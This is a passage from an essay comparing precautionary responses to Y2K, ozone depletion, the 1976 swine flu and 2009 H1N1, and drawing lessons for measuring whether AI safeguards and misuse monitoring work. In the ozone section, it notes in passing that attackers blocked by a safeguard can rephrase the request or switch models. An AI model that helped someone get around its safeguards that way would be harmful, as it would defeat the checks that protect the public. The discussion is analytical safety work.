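Defenders of the repair reply that late starters benefited from work others had already done. According to the final report of the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), fixing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and experts expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents, because programmers developed tools that found and fixed dates automatically. Late starters also learned what they could ignore. Engineers initially worried that elevators would stop, but after about a year of testing they found that elevators were fine, and nobody who started in 1999 had to repeat the tests.

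Quiggin has a good answer to this, which is to ask why Australia didn't wait too if late starters did so well. Perhaps it should have, for many of its systems. But someone had to pay for the tools and the tests, and the largest organizations could not have waited. Koskinen says the major banks needed several years, and US federal agencies were still working on the problem in mid-1999, four years after they began.

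Late starters also did more than outsiders noticed. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the closing report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, suggests that observers underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Many organizations abroad turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or had extra staff on duty overnight.

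A further reply is that countries with fewer computers had less to fix. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. The Cooperation Center tried to adjust for the difference by dividing each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, as a rough stand-in for computers. Thomas reproduces some of the figures:

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
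|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy supposedly did nothing, but it spent about half as much per line as the United States, which is a substantial amount. These figures cover only 1999, however, and the Americans had started years earlier. Dividing the Commerce Department's $100 billion by the same number of lines gives about $580 per line, so the full gap was probably wider than the table suggests. There were low spenders, and they did avoid disaster.

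### Faults that got through

They still had some trouble. The Senate committee's list of reported failures runs to more than ten pages. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its 1999 data. More than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. The committee could not verify each report or be sure that Y2K was the cause. Most of the failures did little harm. For example, a video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that seemed to be 100 years overdue.

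Fixing on failure works well for a bill like that, because anyone can see that it is wrong. It worked badly at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, which screened pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome. The risk depends partly on the mother's age, and from January 4, 2000 the hospital's software got the age wrong. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that the hospital told 150 women their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. Staff noticed odd results but attributed them to a different mix of patients, and the error lasted until May 24. An official inquiry blamed overconfidence, since the service had worked well before.

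The Pentagon's most embarrassing failure came at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when a computer failed at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that this cut communications with a satellite for two to three hours and hampered its operation the next day. Thomas attributes the failure to a faulty Y2K fix and says that only a trickle of data came through for several days. If so, the repair caused the damage, and the failure doesn't show what would have happened without a repair.

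It also damaged trust. CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* says that officials had repeatedly said on New Year's Eve that Y2K had not affected any defense systems. The *Chicago Tribune* then reported that the satellites had been nearly blind for almost three days. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, denied this but said that some details had to stay secret, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. Bacon called the dispute "a test of credibility between the Pentagon and the press" in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on January 13. The Pentagon had spent $3.6 billion fixing several thousand systems, but it was now arguing about one of them using evidence it could not make public.

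### What the comparison can settle

The low spenders show that the most extreme forecasts were wrong. A country could start late, do a modest amount of work and get through New Year without a breakdown of society. They also make it likely that rich countries wasted money on systems where a wrong date hardly mattered. (A programmer who commented on one of Quiggin's blog posts remembered filling out a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that did not use dates at all.)

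Comparisons with countries that spent less, such as Italy, cannot show what would have happened if no one had repaired anything. Italy in 1999 used software that American companies had already corrected, and its banks dealt with foreign banks that had spent years on the problem. Those repairs helped protect Italy, much as vaccinated neighbors help protect an unvaccinated child. The comparison gives a rough estimate of what one more country would have gained by spending more while others were also spending. That gain may be very small even if the repair as a whole was worth the money.

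Koskinen agreed that many smaller organizations fixed things late and got through well, and Quiggin agreed that critical systems needed repair. The two sides still disagree about how much of the money went to systems that mattered, and no one kept the figures that would settle the question.

The amount that organizations spent is not much evidence of danger either. Quiggin argues that a manager who chose to fix on failure would get little thanks for saving money, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke. A manager who fixed everything was safe, since a quiet New Year would look like success. Under the cost-loss rule, the manager's threshold for acting was lower than the company's, because the company paid for the precaution while the manager's own job was part of the loss. Koskinen, who was defending the spending, described the same incentive, saying that after a major failure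 no one could have got away with pointing to the money they had saved.

### The records that would have helped

Afterward, hardly anyone checked whether the repairs had been worth the money. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its government's 17-page report on the spending did not compare costs with benefits. The US Senate committee judged that the effort was justified, but it had spent two years urging people to make it. Phillimore and Davison (2002) noted in *A precautionary tale* how little people discussed whether the spending had been worthwhile. The usual answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side".

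The failures were hard to count because there was little reason to report them. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported some there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* says Bennett told the Senate that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their Y2K problems. Successes were just as hard to see. In surveys before New Year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had heard about almost none of them.

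People who worked on the repair describe dramatic failures. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward in 1997, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant did the same in 1998, and its computers shut down the reactor. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have stopped. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, dismisses such claims as anecdotes. That undervalues tests that a company actually ran, but a few dramatic failures aren't enough to establish how common the fault was.

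A better record came from the food company Kraft, which tested 832 of the small computers that control its factory equipment. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, or about three machines. Kraft considered all 832 critical because it would have to destroy any food that a machine might have undercooked. An outsider can see from these numbers that the fault was real but rare. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips (the chips inside machines and appliances) to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. The biggest fear about Y2K was therefore largely mistaken, and experts had good evidence of this before the new year.

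To show that the repairs had worked, organizations would have needed a list, made before the repairs began, of their systems and which ones used dates. Many had never made one, and the Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Organizations would also have needed the result of every test, including the passes, and a log of each fault with its cost and likely consequence. The consequence matters because "failure" was a loose term. The Cooperation Center says that in power and telephone equipment it often meant that managers would get incorrect information while the service continued.

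Software also allowed a test that is impossible for most disasters, where researchers have to rely on models. An organization could have kept unrepaired copies of some randomly chosen systems and run them past midnight on isolated machines. The results would have given a direct estimate of what the repair prevented, at least within that organization.

Without such records, people have kept the opinions they started with. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, reports that hardly anyone has changed their mind. Programmers at large organizations remember fixing real faults, small businesses remember a nuisance, and most of the public remembers another false alarm. Quiggin's own side got "vindication, but no credit". Thomas, who ran international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte for several years, complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on other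 dangers, such as climate change. This is an impression, and Thomas has a stake in the matter, but Loeb has similarly noticed that people often remember a successful response to a crisis as a joke.

### What Y2K says about AI

Loeb's 2026 essay draws a lesson from Y2K about the less dramatic dangers of AI, and does not claim that Y2K can tell us whether AI will destroy the world. Two-digit years began as a sensible way to save money, became a standard, and decades later threatened systems that people depended on without knowing it. Loeb suggests watching for similar choices now, as banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry adopt AI to save money. People who refuse to use AI may still come to depend on it, just as people who never touched a computer in 1999 depended on the ones that ran the power grid.

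This is a good reason to record where AI is in use, and Y2K shows how hard it is to make an inventory later. Loeb also worries that talk of extinction may distract people from these duller risks. That may be true, but Y2K gives no reason to think the extreme warnings about AI are wrong. The worst Y2K forecasts failed largely because few chips depended on the year, which has no bearing on what an AI system might do.

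The two problems differ in ways that mostly make AI warnings harder to believe and act on. Y2K had a fixed date, so Quiggin and the doomsayers could make opposite predictions and everyone could see who was right. The Cooperation Center found that officials in charge of national repairs almost always made more accurate predictions than outside organizations. The Center was not neutral, since it worked closely with those officials. But the officials had a strong reason to be careful, because they knew the public would check their claims on January 1. An AI company that reports on the safety of its own model faces no such date.

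Programmers also knew how to repair a two-digit year and could test whether the repair had worked. Some of the AI dangers that people warn about, such as losing control of a system much smarter than its makers, have no repair that is known to work.

Finally, nobody wanted the Y2K fault to happen, so engineers could publish what they found without worrying much that it would help an enemy. In mid-1999, for example, US chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure listing the systems at risk and how to fix them. Sharing the evidence made the repair cheaper for everyone. A similar brochure on how an AI model could help someone make a pathogen would be an information hazard.

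## The ozone layer: measuring a harm that did not happen

Few organizations kept records that would show what the Y2K repair prevented, but scientists have such records for the ozone layer, starting thirty years before governments agreed to protect it. They can also use chemistry to estimate how much damage the agreement prevented. This makes the ozone layer the best counterexample to the idea that successful prevention leaves no trace.

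Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet (UV) light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them popular but also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the ozone layer, where UV light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it takes an oxygen atom from one, passes it on, and is then free to react with another.

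Nobody had measured any loss of ozone at the time. Molina and Rowland relied on laboratory chemistry and CFC production figures, and they published their reasoning for any chemist to check. Manufacturers objected, correctly, that the theory was unproven, and argued that regulators should wait for a measured loss. But CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, so by the time anyone could measure the damage, the CFCs already released would go on to cause much more. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

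The forecasts also changed. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1984, then, the newest estimates supported the view that the original warning had been exaggerated.

A year later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay. October ozone there had fallen by about a third, from roughly 300 Dobson units to 200. (A hundred Dobson units is a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at ground-level pressure.) They could detect the drop because the station had been measuring ozone since 1957, for reasons unrelated to CFCs. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

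Molina and Rowland had been right about chlorine, but no one had forecast a sudden collapse of ozone over Antarctica. The chemist Susan Solomon led expeditions in 1986 and 1987 that found the explanation. According to AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, the expeditions showed that clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere provide surfaces on which the chemicals from CFCs react and destroy ozone.

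Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, while scientists were still establishing what caused the hole. It initially required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. In March 1988, an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well. Days later, more than a decade after its promise, DuPont announced that it would stop.

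### Running the atmosphere twice

Scientists use a "world avoided" study to estimate what the controls prevented. They use a computer model of the atmosphere that calculates winds, temperatures, sunlight and chemical reactions over many simulated years. They first run it with CFC levels as they were and are expected to be under the treaty, and compare the results with real measurements. If the model cannot reproduce the measured ozone levels, there is no reason to trust its results for a world without the controls. They then run the same model with CFCs growing unchecked. The difference between the two runs is the estimate of what the controls prevented.

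The best-known example is *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009). In its simulation without controls, CFCs and similar chemicals grow by 3% a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s.

| Simulated year | The uncontrolled world |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% less ozone worldwide than in 1980 |
| about 2040 | the global average falls below 220 Dobson units |
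| 2050s | ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses |
| about 2060 | summer UV that burns skin has more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes |
| 2065 | 67% less ozone worldwide than in 1980 |

Scientists define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). By that definition, the figure for 2040 means that an average place on Earth would have been inside the hole.

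Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, extended the method to plants, which strong UV light damages. They fed the loss of ozone into models of plant growth, the carbon cycle and the climate. Without the controls, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The air would contain an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the planet by another 0.5 to 1.0°C. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* reports that the extra warming from both sources would total about 2.5°C.

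Some of these estimates are more solid than others. Chemists have measured how chlorine destroys ozone, and the Antarctic hole gave them a severe real case to test their models on. No forest has lived under the UV levels that Young and colleagues simulated, so their result depends on extrapolating from much milder exposure. All-geo's *It's official*, a geologists' blog post, points out that the earlier model was also incomplete, because it left out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea temperatures and the chemical effects of more UV light reaching the lower atmosphere.

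The biggest weakness is the assumption about how people would have behaved. Growth of 3% a year for 90 years multiplies a quantity by 14, while 1% a year multiplies it by less than 2.5. UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* says that Young and colleagues also assumed 3%. It is hard to believe that governments would have let CFC use grow until 2065 while ozone vanished over their own cities. Paul Young, who led the 2021 study, told Advanced Science News that "we can hope that we never would have reached the catastrophic world" in the simulation. So the studies show what unlimited CFCs would have done to the atmosphere, but not what the treaty achieved compared with whatever governments would have done instead, perhaps ten years later.

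A more modest comparison avoids most of this problem. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), quotes Paul Newman, the lead author of the 2009 study, as saying that this year's ozone hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That is an increase of roughly 10% to 20%. The estimate is much less dramatic than a worldwide collapse, but it is easier to defend because the atmosphere did contain that much chlorine in 2000 and nobody has to guess how industry would have grown.

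### Telling recovery from good weather

The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working, and judging by it would have led to opposite conclusions in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than 25% below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps the air over Antarctica cold.

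In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked at the pattern of ozone changes across heights and months instead of total ozone. They used models to estimate the pattern that a fall in ozone-destroying chemicals would produce on its own. They did the same for greenhouse gases, which also affect ozone, and simulated how much ozone varies naturally. Then they compared these patterns with satellite measurements from 2005 onward. Weather can raise total ozone for a few years, but it is unlikely to raise it at just the heights and in just the months that the chemistry predicts. September is especially useful because chlorine is actively destroying ozone then, while weather has more influence later in the season.

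The observed pattern matched the one expected from the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals. The confidence level was 95%, which means that natural variation alone would produce so good a match less than 5% of the time, provided the models simulate natural variation correctly. It is not the share of the recovery that the treaty caused. MIT News describes the study as the first to show with high statistical confidence that the recovery is mainly due to the reduction in those chemicals.

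The pattern took until about 2018, some three decades after the treaty, to become this clear, mostly because CFCs last so long. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. But WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since 2000, measured against the level before the hole appeared.

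WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the evidence every four years. The latest full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and emissions of chemicals used as factory raw materials, which the treaty largely exempts, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

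### Emissions that nobody had reported

Monitoring is more convincing evidence of success if it can also reveal failure, and in 2018 it did. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, since about 2010. But Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA found that its level in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade.

Scientists can work out emissions from such a change because they know how long the gas lasts. CFC-11 survives for about 50 years on average, so with no new emissions its level would fall by about 2% a year. If it falls by only 1%, yearly emissions must equal about 1% of the CFC-11 already in the air. Old foam and refrigerators leak some, but Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 25%, which old products could not easily explain, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret.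 Other researchers used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

The treaty's members are dealing with a similar discrepancy in HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers. Measurements show more of it in the air than countries' reports can explain. The Ozone Secretariat says that at their November 2026 meeting, the members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports WMO's warning that the network of ground stations is getting smaller. If it shrinks too far, the next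 secret factory could run for longer before anyone notices.

### What the public understood

The chemistry of ozone is no easier to understand than that of climate change, but in the 1980s many people grasped the danger quickly. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, Ungar (2000) argues that people could understand the threat through metaphors they already knew from popular culture, such as a protective shield with a hole in it. The danger also felt immediate and personal, because more UV light meant more skin cancer. Ungar calls the ozone threat a "hot crisis" and argues that climate change lacked both advantages.

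This is a plausible reading of the two cases, but they also differ in other ways. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, so people did not have to give up much to protect the ozone layer. People may find it easier to accept a warning when the remedy is a small change, such as buying a different deodorant.

The simple image of a hole in a shield is easy to remember, but people also reuse it to explain climate change, which is a different problem. According to Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, eight in ten Spaniards believe that the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change. In a US study described by Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, 73% thought that it contributes at least a little. The main cause is heat-trapping gases from burning fossil fuels, but according to NCSE's *Misconception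 Monday*, people who blame the hole usually imagine that it lets in extra heat from the sun. Open University course material notes that news coverage had not blamed the ozone hole for climate change, so people seem to have made the connection themselves.

These surveys measured what people think causes climate change, so they do not show whether people know that the ozone layer is recovering or whether they credit the treaty. Journalists at least have the measurements they need to explain a bad year. In November, the headline of ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) also said that long-term recovery remained on track. No reporter could have written a similar headline about Y2K in January 2000, because there was no long series of measurements to report.

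### What AI misuse has and lacks

Ozone scientists could show that prevention worked because they had a measurable quantity, a record of it from before the treaty, physics that even the manufacturers came to accept, and instruments that kept running afterward. They also had the unwelcome advantage that prevention came late. If governments had banned CFCs in 1974, scientists would probably have had no Antarctic hole or recovery to measure, and only a model as evidence that the ban had been necessary.

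AI companies can test how much a model helps with a dangerous task, count the requests its safeguards block, and count the software flaws it helps repair. But these figures resemble CFC production figures more than ozone measurements, because they track a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself. Governments can count cyberattacks, but victims often don't report them, and investigators may not know whether the attacker used AI. Biological attacks are so rare that the count would probably stay near zero for years whether or not safeguards prevented one.

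A baseline is easier to get, if someone records it in time. Reports of security breaches go back to well before AI could help with hacking. A company can also keep a version of its model without safeguards and give both versions the same tasks, much as Newman and colleagues simulated the same atmosphere twice. This would show what the safeguards block, but not how many people would have attempted an attack or how many of the people stopped would have succeeded some other way.

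That gap is hard to close because AI misuse has no equivalent of the ozone chemistry. Chlorine reacts the same way whatever people do, but attackers who meet a safeguard can rephrase the request, switch to another model or give up. Researchers have no accepted theory for converting a measured uplift into an expected number of attacks. Estimates of what prevention achieved against epidemics are disputed for a similar reason, because people change their behavior there too.

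AI misuse is also harder to monitor from outside. CFC-11 from a secret factory mixes into air that any laboratory can sample, so Montzka and colleagues did not need the factory's cooperation or location. When someone misuses a chatbot, usually only the company that runs it can see the conversation, and if they use a model downloaded to their own computer, no one else may be able to see it. Outside reviewers with access to a company's logs could check its claims about misuse of its own service, but they would not see what people do with downloaded models.

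## Influenza and COVID-19: disputes over whether the alarm was justified

When a new virus appears, health officials have to decide what to do within weeks, before they know how far it will spread or how many people it will kill. Three of these decisions led to years of argument. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic that turned out milder than officials had feared. In 2020 governments imposed lockdowns to slow COVID-19, which killed huge numbers of people, and the argument is about how many more would have died without the lockdowns.

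### 1976: no plan for stopping

In January 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died after going on an overnight hike while ill. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for epidemics, found that he and several others had a swine influenza virus. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Thirteen recruits fell ill from the swine virus and up to 500 may have caught it, but investigators found no person-to-person spread outside the camp.

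*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the program, reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. On March 10 a panel of outside experts met at the CDC. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none mentioned a number at the meeting. Few expected the disease to be severe. Someone who saw a 2% chance that the virus would spread, and a 2% chance that it would then be as deadly as in 1918, put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500.

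Within days, the risk sounded much greater. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". On March 15, Mathews wrote to the president's budget director that the 1918 virus would return in the fall, and gave a projection of one million American deaths.

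Preparing could be reasonable despite the low odds. The program's budget was about $137 million. Under the cost-loss rule, a 2% chance of a pandemic would justify spending that much if vaccination would prevent more than about $6.9 billion of harm. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to $685 million. A severe pandemic could have done that much damage.

But Sencer's memo combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine almost immediately, because they grew it in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. One panel member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. A *New York Times* reporter who was there told Neustadt and Fineberg that Alexander was serious and got no answer.

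Sencer's staff rejected a stockpile because people need about two weeks to develop immunity after vaccination, while the virus makes people ill within days, and air travelers could carry it across the country before clinics were ready. State officials who were skeptical of the program later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. No one tested this, and two months might have been too slow.

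By July there had been no new cases anywhere for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. President Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. The government's senior health official, Theodore Cooper, replied that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown. This was accurate, and it kept the program going because an unknown probability, unlike an estimate of 10%, could not be lowered when no new cases appeared.

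Vaccination began on October 1. In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. By early estimates, the risk was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that means roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. A more recent review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, gives a similar figure, one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials suspended the program on December 16. They could have accepted this risk during a real pandemic, but only one person that fall had caught swine influenza without a known link to pigs.

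Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism, in the chapter *Reflections*, is that no one decided in advance what evidence would change the plan. They would have liked officials to state the probability of a pandemic, but doubted that doctors would agree to. Instead, they recommend asking, as Alexander did, what evidence would make the government change course and what the new course would be. The government could have made the vaccine and then waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

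They also wanted officials to publish a list of the plan's assumptions. Sencer's plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough and that the program would need no new liability law. By the end of June, trials had shown that one dose did not protect children, and insurers were refusing to cover the manufacturers, so Congress had to pass a law. A public list would have let anyone see that the plan needed to be reconsidered.

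Sencer and Millar, who ran the program, defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone is "worthy of serious question and debate". Their claim that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic is less convincing, because Sencer's own memo states near the start that it killed 450,000 Americans. Edwin Kilbourne, the influenza expert who had pushed hardest for immediate vaccination, also stood by his advice decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

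It is hard to tell how much the program reduced trust. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had "lost its innocence", and the two expected critics to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They thought the effect on the general public was probably small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it.

The weekly vaccination figures are a little more informative. On October 11, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after getting their shots, and nine states suspended vaccination. Even so, 2.4 million people got the vaccine that week, and 6.4 million in the second week of November. But part of the rise came from states that were only then starting to vaccinate, and polls showed that fewer and fewer people intended to get a shot.

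The CDC could have predicted the Pittsburgh deaths. About 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. Officials had discussed this beforehand but not told the public, partly because they feared fewer people would get vaccinated. They released the figure only after the deaths were national news, when it sounded like an excuse.

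Alexander's question also applies to AI companies that restrict a model because it might be dangerous. A company can say in advance which results would lead it to lift or tighten the restriction, even if it has to keep the test questions secret.

### 2009: the committee without names

A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico in the spring of 2009. By June 11 there were confirmed cases in 74 countries, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic on the advice of an Emergency Committee. Medical News Today reported that the committee had 16 members and that WHO had named only its chair.

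WHO's pandemic declaration was expensive because it triggered contracts that some European governments had signed to buy vaccine, though Poland had declined to buy any. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* puts British spending on drugs and vaccines at about £1 billion, and vaccine makers' profits from the vaccines at £4.5 billion to £6.5 billion. A year after the declaration, according to the BMJ editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), Britain and France had huge unused stocks and were trying to get out of their contracts.

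Whether this was a false alarm depends on what WHO had warned about. Its official definition of a pandemic was based only on how widely a disease had spread, and H1N1 reached more than 200 countries and territories. But a page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase in May 2009, a few weeks before the declaration, without explaining why. People who had read the old description could reasonably say that what WHO predicted had not happened.

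Cohen and Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, published in the BMJ in June 2010, reported that scientists who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies. One of them, Fred Hayden, wrote the 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs while Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting. According to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*, the guidance advised governments to consider securing a supply of antivirals. Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* points out that the scientists had declared these interests elsewhere. That is a fair defense of the scientists, but it doesn't excuse WHO, whose readers could not see the declarations.

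The Council of Europe, then an organization of 47 countries, went further. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report to the council's parliamentary assembly, the British politician Paul Flynn complained of wasted money, unjustified fear and possible influence by drug companies. The assembly endorsed these conclusions and said there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the danger (PACE, 2010). Chan replied in a speech that critics would have accused WHO of failing to protect people if the virus had become deadlier (IP-Watch, *Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds*, 2010). They probably would have, but an official who really had exaggerated the danger could truthfully say the same.

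An external review was a better test. WHO appointed a committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 swine flu program, and gave it unrestricted access to internal documents. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. Their report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), divides the criticisms roughly as follows.

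| Criticism of WHO | The Fineberg committee's conclusion |
|---|---|
| It kept its advisers' names secret | Upheld: the secrecy was well meant but fed suspicion |
| It handled conflicts of interest badly | Upheld: its procedures were too weak, and it published the interests too late |
| It changed the definition of a pandemic | Partly upheld: it altered web pages without notice, but to match the definition it already intended |
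| It exaggerated the danger | Mostly rejected: the early evidence was alarming, though WHO lacked a clear measure of severity |
| It rushed to declare a pandemic | Rejected: it waited until the spread was undeniable |
| Drug companies influenced its decisions | Rejected: no evidence of actual or attempted influence |

The committee argued that critics should judge WHO's assessment of the danger by what people knew at the time. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 the US president's science advisers described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of American deaths, but 87% of the dead were under 65, which is very unusual for influenza.

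This is a good defense of the first decisions, but not of WHO's failure to update its forecasts. Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on risk communication, told Cohen and Carter that WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of two billion cases. He said WHO kept to this figure even after a winter in Australia and New Zealand in which only one or two people in a thousand caught the virus. Ford's officials had similarly stuck to "unknown" as the evidence changed.

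The committee's finding on drug companies is persuasive but not conclusive, because WHO set up the review and a search of files and interviews can miss a private conversation. The best evidence against the charge is that WHO delayed the declaration, whereas an organization working for vaccine makers would have hurried it. Two Canadian doctors, quoted by Inside Story, gave a simpler explanation: "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". WHO and many governments had spent years planning for a bird influenza that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, and then used those plans for a much milder disease.

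The secrecy was the easiest mistake to avoid. To protect its expert advisers from outside pressure, WHO usually withholds their names until a consultation ends, often after a single day. But this committee met nine times between April 2009 and August 2010, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, so its members stayed anonymous for more than a year. When WHO published the names, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, and that it had considered none serious enough to exclude anyone. These declarations might have seemed minor in June 2009, but by August 2010 WHO looked as if it had been hiding them.

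An AI company may need to hide the details of a biology test, but naming its advisers is not an information hazard. The company can still say who reviewed the details, who paid the reviewers, and what other work the reviewers do for it.

Trust did fall in at least one country. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination during the 2009 influenza A(H1N1) pandemic in France* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) reported that the share of French adults with an unfavorable view of vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. But surveys taken five years apart cannot separate the effect of an exaggerated alarm from that of worries about a new vaccine or dislike of the government's campaign. Much of the change also came before the BMJ's investigation, so the investigation cannot have caused all of it.

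US officials had carefully studied the lessons of 1976. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, still found that the government's messages about the 2009 vaccine, the news coverage and the public's beliefs did not match.

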